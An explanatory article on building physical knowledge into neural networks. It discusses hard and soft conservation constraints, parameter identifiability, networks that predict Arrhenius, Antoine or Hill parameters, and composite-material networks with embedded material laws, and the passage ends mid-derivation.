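# Building Physical Knowledge into Neural Networks for Interpretability and Data Efficiency

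## What it means to build physical knowledge into a network

Physics-informed machine learning is a group of methods for training neural networks on scientific problems where scientists already know part of the answer. That part may be a conservation law, a symmetry, the shape of a curve, or an older model that works fairly well. Researchers build this knowledge into the network or its training for two reasons. First, labelled examples in science are expensive, since each may require a laboratory run or a season of fieldwork, and a network that starts with some physics ought to need fewer of them. Second, the network may be easier to interpret. An ordinary network holds thousands or billions of internal numbers with no assigned physical meaning, whereas a network with a physical model inside it may contain a number that should represent a flow rate or a stiffness.

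Some of these hopes can be met while others are not. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 machine maintenance studies on predicting when parts such as bearings and batteries will fail. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional baselines. But the reviewers judged that there was too little evidence for claims that physical knowledge also fixes some other weaknesses of purely data-driven models, including poor generalisation and lack of interpretability.

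### Learning from labelled examples

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. What it computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in that chain. A labelled example is an input paired with its correct output, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones.

Take a settling tank at a water works. Muddy water enters at m kilograms an hour, clear water leaves over the top at y₁, and sludge leaves through the bottom at y₂. A network receives an input x, made up of m, the temperature and whatever else the plant records, and returns two predictions, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂. Training on n examples minimises a loss, here the mean squared error:

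MSE = (1/2n) Σ [(ŷ₁ − y₁)² + (ŷ₂ − y₂)²]

In steady operation nothing accumulates in the tank, so y₁ + y₂ = m. The network has two outputs, and nothing in it forces them to add up to m.

The loss measures error only on the training examples, but the plant needs accurate predictions of tomorrow's readings. An underfitted model is too rigid to follow the real relation, so it makes large errors on old and new cases alike. Overfitting happens when a model is flexible enough to reproduce every training example, noise included, but makes large errors between them. It is likely when there are few labels, because many different solutions fit them. For example, a polynomial of order 15 has sixteen coefficients, so infinitely many such polynomials pass exactly through any ten data points. The loss is zero for all of them, which gives no basis for choosing one. A network with a million weights and two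 hundred tank readings has the same problem.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a polynomial of order 15 trained with a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² added to the loss, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is larger than one. This penalises high-order coefficients more heavily, so if the data lie on a straight line, training settles on that line. Wilson fitted this polynomial, an unpenalised one and a polynomial of order 2 to three problems, each over a range of training-set sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every size.

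A bound that Wilson uses shows how such a preference saves labels. Before seeing any data, give each candidate solution h in a countable list a probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error of h ≤ training error of h + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

where Δ is the range of the loss and n the number of examples. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 and the gap between true and training error may be at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. If the bias gives the right solution one chance in a million, the formula requires about 840 examples. At one chance in a hundred it requires about 380. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real networks often do much better, but it makes the logic plain. Physics saves labels by moving probability towards the right solution. Wrong physics moves probability away from it and raises the bill.

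### Data, loss and architecture

Physical knowledge can enter a network through its architecture, its data, or its training procedure. Much of the literature, including Braun and colleagues, calls these "inductive bias," "observational bias," and "learning bias," respectively. Using "inductive bias" for all three is more convenient, since each changes which solution training arrives at.

The mildest option is to let the data carry the physics. The plant may own a simulator s that balances mass, so that s₁(x) + s₂(x) = m for every input. Engineers can run it on extra inputs and add the results to the measured set D:

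D′ = D ∪ {(xⱼ, s(xⱼ))}

The network and the loss do not change. The network can still represent functions that create or destroy water, but training on the examples steers it away from them, at least in the region the examples cover.

The loss can also carry the physics, through a penalty on the imbalance:

L = (1 − α) · MSE + α · (1/n) Σ (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ − m)²

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The constraint is soft, meaning that training encourages balance but the trained network may still violate it. The penalty term contains no labels, so training can also apply it to inputs whose outflows nobody measured. Physics-informed neural networks, which penalise violations of a differential equation, work on the same principle. The drawback is that α is hard to choose. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) varied the penalty weight from 0.1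 to 100. In one test problem, the lowest weight gave the best validation error but satisfied the constraint poorly, and the right compromise differed from problem to problem.

Building the law into the architecture removes that choice. Let the network, written g, predict only the overflow, and compute the sludge by subtraction:

ŷ₁ = g(x), ŷ₂ = m − ŷ₁

The two outputs add up to m whatever the weights are. This is a hard constraint, meaning that the network satisfies it for every input because of how it is built. In a variant, the network returns a fraction φ between 0 and 1, and the outputs are ŷ₁ = φm and ŷ₂ = (1 − φ)m, which also rules out negative flows.

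Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, compared hard constraints, soft constraints and no constraints on a far larger version of the same problem. Their network emulated the small-scale convection and clouds in a climate model. It had 304 inputs and more than 200 outputs, and was meant to conserve energy, water, and longwave and shortwave radiation. As they raised α, the weight on the soft constraint, the conservation error fell and the prediction error rose. The hard-constrained network, which computed four outputs as remainders, had a prediction error within 3% of the lowest reached by any unconstrained network, and satisfied the conservation laws to about a billionth of a percent. The remainder outputs had systematically larger errors than the others, but giving them more weight in the loss could correct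 this.

That experiment had plenty of labeled data, with 42 million training samples, so it does not test data efficiency. Enforcing conservation laws made the network's predictions physically consistent, which matters a great deal in a climate model that runs for decades, but slightly reduced average accuracy. Consistency also did not help the network generalize. Beucler and colleagues note that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training set, for instance in the tropics of a warmer climate.

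In the tank example, the two predicted flows have errors e₁ and e₂. If the true flows balance, the predicted flows are out of balance by e₁ + e₂, and a hard constraint forces e₁ = −e₂. A network that predicts 20 kilograms too much overflow will therefore predict 20 kilograms too little sludge, so it conserves mass exactly even though both predictions are wrong.

A hard constraint does worse when it is misspecified, meaning that the law does not hold for the data. Suppose the tank leaks. Of 100 kilograms an hour, 60 leave over the top, 36 through the bottom, and 4 seep into the ground unmetered. The hard-constrained network must return two numbers that add up to 100, and the least-squares compromise is 62 and 38. Both are 2 kilograms too high, and more readings will not help. With the soft constraint and α = 0.1, minimising L gives about 60.6 and 36.6. An unconstrained network reaches 60 and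 36 once it has enough data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns more generally that a hard constraint with the wrong invariant biases a model in ways that a soft penalty would not. Wilson goes further and regards hard restrictions as unnecessary, citing work on symmetries in which a soft preference often did as well as an exact constraint when the symmetry was exact and much better when it was only approximate. It is less clear whether that carries over to very small data sets and to other kinds of law.

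### From bioreactors to a research field

The combination of networks and scientific models is older than the current vocabulary. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling*, worked on a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow while nutrient flows in. Mass balances describe much of what happens there. The concentration X of cells, for example, follows

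dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X

where F is the feed rate and V the volume. The second term is dilution, which is bookkeeping. The growth rate μ is the hard part, because it depends on conditions in the vessel in ways that first principles do not supply. In the hybrid model of Psichogios and Ungar, a network estimates the unmeasured process parameters and the balance equations do the rest. They reported that it interpolated and extrapolated much more accurately than a plain network, was easier to analyse and interpret, and needed significantly fewer training examples. So both of the field's hopes were in place by 1992.

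Chemical engineers came to call such systems hybrid models, and control engineers called them grey-box models. The present field got its common name much later from a review by Karniadakis, Kevrekidis, Lu and colleagues (2021). *Physics-informed machine learning* covers networks that train partly on physical laws, enforced at random points in space and time, and architectures that satisfy some physical invariants automatically. It counts physical, mathematical and even purely empirical knowledge as prior knowledge, so a curve that engineers have fitted for decades without a theory behind it qualifies.

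### Three meanings of an interpretable variable

A latent variable is a quantity the network computes between its input and its output. Authors call latent variables interpretable for different reasons.

The simplest way to give a quantity in a network a physical meaning is to build that meaning into the architecture. In the tank network, φ is the share of the feed that leaves over the top, because the architecture multiplies the feed m by φ to get the overflow. φ has this meaning before training starts, and as a ratio it has no unit. This guarantees little about its value. In the leaking tank, φ settles at 0.62 while the true share is 0.60, but it still represents that share.

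A stronger claim is that the variable matches an independent measurement. Suppose the network first computes a settling speed v for the mud particles, a textbook formula converts v into φ, and the training data contain no values of v. Someone could check v by timing particles as they sink through a glass column. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) contrasts temperature, which physics defines independently of any particular thermometer, with quantities that a model learns for itself, which have no meaning fixed in advance. Calling v a settling speed is therefore a hypothesis until another procedure gives the same values.

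The remaining claim is that the network uses v as the settling speed. If it does, raising v by hand should send more mass to the bottom outlet. A network can contain a number that tracks settling speed closely but plays no part in the output. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) reports this kind of problem in networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow. Researchers usually look for a physical quantity inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from the latent variables. In exploratory work, a probe's direction tracked the spectral shape of the flow (how its energy divides between large and small swirls) almost perfectly, but pushing the latent variables along that direction changed nothing in the flow the network produced.

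A network is forced to use a built-in physical formula only if the output has no path around it. Many hybrid models add a second, unconstrained network to correct the formula's errors, and this correction can account for some of the effect that the formula's named variable should capture.

### When the data cannot fix a value

Even a correct formula may leave its variables undetermined. Take

y = a · b · x

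and suppose the data lie exactly on y = 6x. Then a = 2 and b = 3 fit perfectly. So do 1 and 6, or 12 and 0.5. For any nonzero k, replacing a by ka and b by b/k leaves every prediction unchanged, so more measurements of x and y cannot help. The data fix the product and nothing else. Engineers meet this formula when they measure how fast oxygen enters a bioreactor: the rate is a transfer coefficient, times the surface area of the bubbles per unit volume, times a concentration difference. They usually report the first two as a single number.

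A parameter or latent variable is identifiable if the training data can determine its value, up to stated ambiguities. Formally, according to *Think before you fit* (2025), different parameter values must lead to different probability distributions for the observations. A parameter can meet this condition and still be poorly determined because the data are too few or too noisy, which better data can fix. If a model depends on two parameters a and b only through their product a · b, the problem is structural, and *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) states that extra data do not remove it unless they include a new kind of output. Otherwise, the modeler can take the value of one parameter from the literature or merge the two into one.

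Networks make the problem worse. If one network computes a from the temperature and another computes b, the factor k can itself vary with temperature, so any function of temperature can be shifted from one network to the other. Free latent variables are even less constrained. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that without identifiability, an invertible remixing of the latent variables fits just as well, so the name given to any one of them is unstable. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that the ambiguity is milder for classification. Under its assumptions, and with enough dimensions, the best network recovers the true latent variables up to a linear mixture. Getting one variable per neuron required added constraints, which in one setting were non-negative activations and a penalty on large ones.

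In *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition*, Meacci, Farina and colleagues (2026) tracked the wet mass of rapeseed batches of about 5 grams in water at four temperatures. At 50 °C the mass rose, peaked and then fell, so they modelled it as uptake minus loss and trained a small network to learn how each changed over time. Both terms have names and units, but an earlier and larger loss, balanced by a larger uptake, gives the same wet mass. Without a further constraint, the learned amplitudes rose to 3.9 grams, more than the largest net gain in the data, 2.65 grams. The researchers therefore added a penalty that selects the smallest loss compatible with the measurements. This is a reasonable convention, but the resulting split between uptake and loss depends on the penalty, because the data do not determine it.

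### Tests that can separate physics from luck

A physics-informed network may outperform a plain one because of the physics, because it has fewer weights, or because it was tuned more carefully. Four kinds of test help distinguish these explanations.

A model is more data-efficient if it needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given error on unseen data. The natural test is to compare learning curves, which plot error against training set size, with and without the physics. A comparison at one size can mislead in either direction. For the leaking tank, the hard-constrained network would probably be more accurate than the unconstrained one with twenty readings and would certainly be less accurate with twenty thousand, because its error levels off at 2 kilograms.

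When a model has several constraints, removing them one at a time shows which ones matter. *Towards Rapid Constitutive Model Discovery from Multi-Modal Data* (2026) goes further with a single condition on the energy stored in a deformed material. It compares networks of the same kind, trained on the same limited data set, with the condition built in, added as a penalty, or left out.

Even if removing the physical structure makes a network worse, any structure at all might have helped. To check, researchers replace the physical structure with a deliberately wrong or random one and train again. Modgil ran an equivalent control on the training data, training one network to predict real fluid flow and another with the same architecture on invented linear dynamics that conserve none of the usual quantities. Probes read three standard measures of swirl and fine structure better from the second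 network, which had never seen real physics. Without this control, finding those quantities in the first network would have looked like evidence that it had learned fluid mechanics.

The last test compares the model with measurements that training did not use, and the choice of measurements matters. *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi, 2026) models a building frame shaken by earthquakes. The model's errors were three to five times smaller when it could use the measured response as it went along than when it had to forecast without it. Its physical structure made the latent states easier to interpret but did not necessarily make the forecasts accurate. In the seed study, the predictions were accurate but the interpretation was untested. Meacci and colleagues predicted randomly held-out weighings with an error of 0.142 grams, of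 which scatter between batches alone accounts for 0.13. Yet this error did not depend on the strength of the penalty that divides the mass between uptake and loss. Held-out weighings, however many, can therefore confirm the predicted mass but not its division into uptake and loss, which could only be tested by measuring the loss itself.

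## Predicting the parameters of a known curve

One version of the tank network returned only the fraction φ, and a fixed multiplication turned it into two flows. The fixed part can also be a curve. Scientists often know the shape of a relation, such as how a reaction speeds up with temperature, but not the numbers in it for a new substance. They write the relation as a parametric form, a formula with a few free numbers. A network can predict those numbers from a description of the substance, and the formula then gives the property.

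The standard example is the Arrhenius law for the rate k of a chemical reaction:

k = A · exp(−Ea/RT)

T is the absolute temperature and R the gas constant. The free parameters are the prefactor A and the activation energy Ea, roughly the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react. For a reaction with Ea = 50 kJ/mol and a rate of 1 at 300 K, in whatever unit, the law gives about 17.5 at 350 K and about 150 at 400 K. A straight line through the first two points gives 34 at 400 K. Most studies work with the logarithm of k, but a straight line in ln k against T through the same two points overshoots, giving about 307 at 400 K.

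A network with a parametric output layer takes the substance as input and predicts the Arrhenius parameters ln A and Ea. Temperature enters only through the Arrhenius equation, which makes the curve's shape a hard constraint but leaves the two parameters free.

### Training through the formula

Training needs no labels for A or Ea. Write a for the predicted ln A and E for the predicted activation energy, so that

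ln k̂ = a − E/(RT)

For one measured rate k, let r = ln k̂ − ln k be the error and L = ½r² the loss. Then

∂L/∂a = r and ∂L/∂E = −r/(RT)

and for any weight w inside the network the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = r · (∂a/∂w − (1/RT) · ∂E/∂w)

The formula is smooth, so the error passes back through it to the weights as it would through any other layer. If the predicted rate is too high, training lowers a and raises E.

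These derivatives also show which measurements can determine a and E. At 300 K, RT is 2.49 kJ/mol, so the gradient from a measurement with respect to E is 0.40 times the gradient with respect to a, with the opposite sign. Repeating the measurement at 300 K gives the same ratio, so it determines only the combination a − E/(RT). Determining a and E separately requires a second temperature. A measurement at 350 K is useful because the ratio there is 0.34, but at 310 K the ratio is 0.39, so a measurement there is nearly a repeat of the one at 300 K.

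### How well the data fix the parameters

Two measurements, k₁ at T₁ and k₂ at T₂, give the activation energy directly:

Ea = R · ln(k₂/k₁) / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

With 5% noise on each rate, ln(k₂/k₁) is uncertain by about 0.07. Measurements at 300 and 310 K then leave Ea uncertain by about 5.5 kJ/mol and the predicted rate at 400 K uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. Measurements at 300 and 350 K reduce these uncertainties to about 1.2 kJ/mol and about 10%. Either way, the fitted curve passes exactly through both points, so the training error is zero and doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

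A network can also learn from the other substances in its training set, which matters because many substances have hardly any data. *GRAPPA* (Hoffmann, Hasse and Jirasek, 2025) trains a network on 227,062 vapour pressures of 24,753 compounds, about a third of which have a single measurement. The network predicts the three parameters of the Antoine equation, ln p = A − B/(C + T), an old empirical formula for the pressure p at which a liquid and its vapour balance. For a compound measured once, the three predicted values must come largely from its resemblance to other compounds. They may be accurate, but that compound's own data cannot confirm them.

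Dose-response curves in pharmacology have the same difficulty. The usual formula is the Hill equation:

y = e₀ + (e₁ − e₀) / (1 + (C/x)^h)

Here x is the dose, e₀ the response without the drug, e₁ the response at very high doses, C the dose with half the full effect, and h the steepness. If every tested dose lies far below C, the curve reduces to e₀ + (e₁ − e₀)(x/C)^h. The data then fix h and the ratio (e₁ − e₀)/C^h, so a strong drug that needs a high dose looks the same as a weak drug that needs a low one. *Decoding cell signaling via optimal transport and information theory* (2026) reports a real example with TNF, a signalling protein. In cells lacking the gene A20, the four-hour responses showed no clear S-shape over the tested range. The fits gave spuriously small values of C despite using thirteen doses, because the doses did not cover the right range.

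One remedy is to fix a parameter by convention. *Improved Machine Learning Predictions of EC50s Using Uncertainty Estimation from Dose–Response Data* sets the steepness to 1 when there are too few points to estimate it. It also judges how far to trust each curve's half-effect dose by how well the curve fits. This catches noisy data, but as the two-point example shows, a curve can fit perfectly even when its parameters are poorly determined. If the laboratory can still choose which doses to measure, a better remedy is to choose informative ones. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) includes an algorithm that finds the concentrations at which all the Hill parameters become identifiable.

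The formula can also be simplified. *DeepSynBa* (Kuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a cancer cell line responds to two drugs together, using a two-dimensional Hill equation with eight predicted parameters. Its main data set has 274,516 response grids of four doses by four. It uses a reduced version of the equation partly because the data could not identify all the parameters of a fuller one. Even so, each grid includes only three non-zero doses of each drug alone, and the equation has three parameters for each drug.

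### Comparisons with direct prediction

*Chemistry-Informed Machine Learning for Polymer Electrolyte Discovery* (Bradford, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) compares two nearly identical networks that predict the ionic conductivity of solid polymers, which might replace the liquid in lithium batteries. The first takes the polymer and the salt as inputs and predicts ln A and Ea, and a final layer with fixed weights then applies the Arrhenius law. The second predicts conductivity directly, with temperature as an ordinary input. The data were 12,383 measurements on 247 polymers, collected from 217 publications. In each of ten rounds of testing, the test set held only polymers absent from training.

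The formula reduced the mean absolute error by 7%, from 1.08 to 1.00, but the error remained large, since 1 on this scale means a factor of ten. It improved the ranking of materials more, raising the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when predicted and measured values come in exactly the same order, from 0.45 to 0.59. The ranking probably matters more to someone choosing which polymers to make next. The gain was largest at very low conductivities. Bradford and colleagues attribute this to the temperature law, since most published measurements are at high temperature and the formula extrapolates them to room temperature.

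Jain, Gurnani and colleagues (2025), in *A physics-enforced neural network to predict polymer melt viscosity*, trained a network to predict the eleven parameters of known formulas. These formulas describe how the viscosity of a molten polymer depends on the length of its chains, the temperature and the shear rate, meaning how fast the melt is forced to flow. The data set had 1,903 points on 93 repeat units, the building blocks of the chains. For a tenth of these units, the researchers trained on one half of the range of one of these three variables and tested on the other half. The error was on average about 36% lower than that of a network that predicted viscosity directly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar known cases, was more accurate when the variable was shear rate.

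They also counted how often each model extrapolated successfully over a wide range, which required both accurate points and a physically correct trend. Because the formula guarantees much of the trend, the "points only" rows below also count cases in which a model predicted the unseen points correctly but continued along a wrong trend.

| Percentage of extrapolations | Chain length | Shear rate | Temperature |
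|---|---|---|---|
| Network with formulas | 80 | 49 | 54 |
| Direct network, points and trend | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Direct network, points only | 69 | 24 | 37 |
| Gaussian process, points and trend | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Gaussian process, points only | 68 | 48 | 35 |

On measured points alone, the formulas still have an advantage, but it is much smaller, and for shear rate the Gaussian process matches them. This count may overstate the baselines' accuracy, because Jain and colleagues treated a prediction as accurate if the measurement fell within the model's own uncertainty band, and the baselines had wide bands in unseen regions. However, 126 of the 1,903 points were not measured. The researchers generated them for short chains by extrapolating the same power law they built into the network, which favours the formulas wherever those points landed in a test set.

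The check on the parameters has a similar weakness. According to theory and experiment, the slope of log viscosity against log chain length is about 1 for short chains and 3.4 for long ones. The network's slopes were within 0.05 and 0.17 of these values on average, but the training loss penalized departures from 1 and 3.4. The other parameters, which had no such penalty, had distributions similar to those from separate fits to well-measured polymers, except that the predicted values for one temperature constant were much lower than some experimental ones. This similarity is weaker evidence than agreement on the values for each polymer would be.

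The named parameters still helped diagnose errors. For polybutadiene, the network got the two slopes nearly right but placed the change between them at too short a chain length and the whole curve too low. A researcher can see from this which measurements to add. Bradford and colleagues could also diagnose the errors for a newly synthesised polymer, because the network predicted the activation energy correctly at two salt concentrations but set the prefactor too low.

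The strongest evidence against this design comes from vapour pressure. *DeepEOSNet* (Pavšek, Mitsos and colleagues, 2025) used 71,730 measurements on 879 molecules and trained each model ten times from different random starts. The models were trained on the lowest 80% of temperatures for each molecule and tested on the highest 20%. The network that predicted vapour pressure directly had a root-mean-square error of 0.12 on a logarithmic scale. The network with the Antoine equation averaged 0.75 and varied widely between runs. Its best run was about as good as the direct network, so the equation can describe the data, and the poor average came from training.

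Pavšek and colleagues then kept a single random temperature per molecule, cutting the training data by about 99%. The direct network's error rose to 0.34 and the Antoine network's to 8.9, although the gap should have closed if built-in physics reduced the need for labels. They point out that one temperature cannot identify three Antoine parameters. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is that the term B/(C + T) becomes enormous when the predicted C is close to −T, so a few bad predictions can greatly inflate the overall error. This would fit the Antoine network's mean absolute error of only 0.64, since a few huge errors affect that measure far less. The Arrhenius law has no such point at ordinary temperatures and is linear in both of the network's outputs, which may be why Bradford and colleagues had less trouble.

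Pavšek and colleagues proposed a compromise:

ln p = Σ tᵢ(T) · bᵢ(molecule)

One network learns the functions tᵢ of temperature, which all molecules share, and another learns the coefficients bᵢ for each molecule. The Arrhenius law is the special case with two terms, t₁ = 1 and t₂ = −1/RT. With one temperature per molecule, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.34 for the direct network, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The coefficients no longer correspond to named physical quantities, so any gain in accuracy comes with a loss of interpretability.

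### Where the formula fails

A formula of the wrong shape limits how accurate the network can be. Bradford and colleagues show this with a polymer whose conductivity curves away from the Arrhenius line. Their network was accurate at high temperature but far off at low temperature. They tried replacing the law with the Vogel–Fulcher–Tammann equation, which has a third parameter and allows such a curve, but the new network still predicted straight Arrhenius lines for every material. A more flexible formula is only useful if the network can learn the extra parameter from the data. Similarly, Hoffmann and colleagues' Antoine network outperformed a published Wagner network on unseen compounds, even though the Wagner equation fits measured vapour pressures better. The two networks also differed in training data, so the choice of equation may not fully explain the result.

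The Antoine network's errors grew below about 1 kPa. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to noisy measurements in that range, but also to the fact that one set of Antoine parameters cannot describe a whole vapour pressure curve. In *Machine Learning of Temperature-dependent Chemical Kinetics Using Parallel Droplet Microreactors* (2025), a fitted reaction model with an Arrhenius temperature dependence systematically underestimated the measured dynamics. This kind of error is at least visible in a plot of the residuals.

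A phase change is more dangerous because the law may hold perfectly on each side of it. Poly(ethylene oxide), the most studied polymer in the battery data, has one activation energy below its melting point and another above, and the network of Bradford and colleagues could not reproduce the two slopes. Suppose a polymer melts at 335 K and has Ea = 50 kJ/mol above that temperature and 100 kJ/mol below. Precise measurements between 350 and 400 K would give 50 kJ/mol with a small uncertainty, but the prediction at 300 K would be about eight times too high. Training on data from both sides would give an intermediate value that is wrong for both phases.

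The remaining failure is that several parameter sets fit the same data. Schertzer, Al Otmi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Physics-Informed Predictions of Degradation Behavior of Polymeric Anion Exchange Membranes*, predict how fuel-cell membranes lose conductivity σ over thousands of hours, using

log σ(t) = log σ∞ + (log σ₀ − log σ∞) / (1 + (t/t₀)^α)

The network predicts the initial conductivity σ₀, the final conductivity σ∞, the halfway time t₀ and the steepness α. The data were 112 time profiles. For each membrane in turn, the researchers trained on all the others plus that membrane's first hours of data, varying the cutoff from 0 to 1,000 hours. This task is similar to extrapolating a learning curve. The formula's forecasts were clearly better than those of a direct network, which sometimes predicted rising conductivity. About 200 hours of data were enough for most membranes.

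But suppose two membranes both have α = 2, and one is heading for 32% of its initial conductivity with t₀ = 1,000 hours while the other is heading for 1% with t₀ = 2,000 hours. After 200 hours both have lost between 4% and 5%, and no realistic measurement could tell them apart. So when a forecast from 200 hours of data succeeds, either the decay was already well under way or the network inferred the final value from similar membranes. Schertzer and colleagues describe the formula as an empirical summary of several chemical processes whose separate rates they could not identify from the data. Many membranes become more conductive at first, probably as they take up water, but the formula cannot describe an increase, so the researchers measured time from each membrane's peak conductivity.

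## Known material laws inside a recurrent network

The polymer and vapour-pressure models end with a known formula whose result depends only on the present inputs. When a material's response also depends on its history, engineers can instead place an established material law between two sets of trained weights and run it step by step through time, much as some river models do with a water balance. Maia, Rocha and colleagues (2022) built such a network for fibre composites in *Physically recurrent neural networks for path-dependent heterogeneous materials*.

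### Strain, stress and memory

Strain, written ε, measures deformation relative to size. A metre-long bar stretched by a millimetre has a strain of 0.1%. Stress, written σ, is the force inside the material per unit area, measured in megapascals (MPa). In a flat sheet, strain and stress each have three components: x, y and shear. A constitutive law, or material law, gives the stress that results from the strain.

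Suppose a metal bar has a stiffness of 200,000 MPa and yields at 200 MPa, which it reaches at 0.1% strain. If it is stretched further to 0.3%, the stress stays at 200 MPa and a strain of 0.2% becomes permanent, or plastic. When the load is then removed, the stress falls to zero at 0.2% strain, although it was 200 MPa at that same strain during loading. A network that receives only the current strain predicts the same stress in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The classical law avoids this with an internal variable, a stored quantity that it updates as the load changes. Here that variable is the plastic strain εᵖ, and the stress is σ = E(ε − εᵖ), where E is the stiffness and ε is the total strain.

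Composites add a second difficulty. Maia and colleagues studied one with stiff elastic fibres, filling 60% of the area, in a softer matrix that yields. Engineers know a law for the fibres and a law for the matrix, but not one for the mixture. Homogenisation replaces the mixture with a single equivalent material, whose stress is the volume average of the local stresses in a representative sample. Finding those stresses means solving for the deformation of the whole sample, here 36 fibres on a mesh of 7,048 elements. A simulation of a larger structure must repeat this for every point at every load step. Simulating a tapered bar of only 64 elements this way took six hours, compared with 0.8 seconds when the trained network replaced the sample.

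### Encoder, material layer and decoder

The network has three parts. A linear encoder turns the overall strain ε into several local strains, one for each of m "fictitious material points":

εⱼ = Eⱼ ε

Here Eⱼ is a trained matrix of three rows and three columns. Next, a material layer applies the unaltered matrix law to each point. The law takes the local strain εⱼ and the point's stored internal variables, returns the local stress σⱼ, and updates the internal variables for the next step. It has no trainable weights. Finally, a linear decoder adds up the local stresses:

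σ̂ = Σ Dⱼ σⱼ

Training compares σ̂ with the overall stress from the full simulation. The training data contain no local stresses, and the fictitious points have no position in the sample, so their histories need not resemble those of any real point in the matrix.

The network contains the matrix law but no fibre law. It can still represent the fibres because they are linear. A matrix point that receives small strains never yields, and the decoder can scale up its stress. Fibres with a nonlinear law would need their own points. *Uncertainty Quantification in Multiscale Modeling of Polymer Composite Materials* (2025) states more generally that the layer must include every nonlinear law in the simulated sample to make accurate predictions.

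### How much data the embedded law saves

In 2022, Maia and colleagues trained their network on 18 curves, each a loading history of 60 steps in which the load only increased and the strain components kept a fixed ratio. They compared it with a recurrent neural network that carries information from step to step in trained memory units instead of a material law.

The recurrent network needed 288 training curves, 16 times as many as the physical network, to match its accuracy on 100 unseen histories of increasing load. The next test set included unloading, which was absent from the physical network's training data. The physical network's accuracy stayed the same because elastic unloading is part of the matrix law. The recurrent network failed on unloading however many increasing-load curves it was trained on. It matched the physical network only with about 32 times as much data, including curves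 with unloading.

The encoder has to learn from data how the overall strain divides among the points, because the embedded law does not determine this, and the 18 simple curves were too few. On random histories in which the ratio between the strain components kept changing, the best physical network had an error of about 9 MPa and the recurrent network about 32 MPa. Training on random histories helped a great deal. The physical network's accuracy then levelled off at around 36 curves, and the network still outperformed a recurrent network trained on 64 times as many. Each curve took 265 seconds to simulate, so 36 curves took under three hours of computing and 2,304 curves about a week.

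Some of this gap may be due to model size rather than physics. The physical network with two points had only 36 weights, while a recurrent unit of the size used here has roughly 50,000, and smaller models overfit less. But such a small network works only because of the embedded law, since 36 ordinary weights could not represent yielding and unloading. A more serious limitation is that the simulation behind the data used exactly the matrix law that the network contains, so the constraint could not be misspecified. It could be misspecified for measurements from real specimens, whose matrix follows any textbook law only approximately.

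### Four ways to add up the stresses

Maia, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency*, varied the decoder while keeping the encoder linear and the matrix law unchanged. The original decoder is dense, so every local stress component can contribute to every overall one. In one four-point network, the largest weight for the overall stress along x belonged to a local stress along y. Real averaging never mixes directions like this, and it gives each piece of material a single weight, its volume. The other decoders are closer to real averaging or to the energy balance behind it.

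| Decoder | What makes up the overall stress along x | Decoder weights for m points |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | All local stress components, each with its own weight | 9m |
| Component | Local stresses along x only | 3m |
| Point | Local stresses along x only, with one weight per point for all directions | m |
| Thermodynamically consistent | All local stress components, with weights taken from the encoder and one scale per point | m |

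All the trained decoder weights are positive. Each decoder also has a normalised version whose weights sum to one, so that a weight can represent a share of the volume. This adds no penalty term and no hyperparameters to tune.

### Why the transposed decoder cannot create energy

A material can store the work done on it or turn it into heat, but it cannot store more energy than it receives. Let ψ be the stored energy per unit volume and let a dot mean the rate of change. The dissipation, the part that becomes heat, must then satisfy

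𝒟 = σ · ε̇ − ψ̇ ≥ 0

An accurate network can break this rule. Suppose the material is the metal bar, still elastic, and the network has two points with a weight of ½ each. The encoder gives them 0.5 and 1.5 times the overall strain. At an overall strain of 0.05%, the local stresses are 50 and 150 MPa, and a point decoder returns their average, 100 MPa. Now stretch the material by a further small amount dε. The work done is 100 dε. The points store

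½ · 50 · 0.5 dε + ½ · 150 · 1.5 dε = 125 dε

so a quarter more energy goes into storage than the load supplies. In the full simulation the local stresses are in balance with one another, which rules this out. The network never solves for that balance.

The thermodynamically consistent decoder starts from the energy instead. Define the overall stored energy as the weighted sum over the points, with local strains from the encoder:

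ψ̂ = Σ wⱼ ψⱼ(εⱼ, αⱼ), εⱼ = Eⱼ ε

where αⱼ are the internal variables of point j. Stress is the derivative of stored energy with respect to strain, so by the chain rule

σ̂ = Σ wⱼ Eⱼᵀ σⱼ

The decoder is thus the transpose of the encoder, scaled by one weight per point. The work done on the whole now equals the work done on the points:

σ̂ · ε̇ = Σ wⱼ (Eⱼᵀ σⱼ) · ε̇ = Σ wⱼ σⱼ · (Eⱼ ε̇) = Σ wⱼ σⱼ · ε̇ⱼ

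Subtracting the rate of change of ψ̂ gives

𝒟̂ = Σ wⱼ (σⱼ · ε̇ⱼ − ψ̇ⱼ) = Σ wⱼ 𝒟ⱼ

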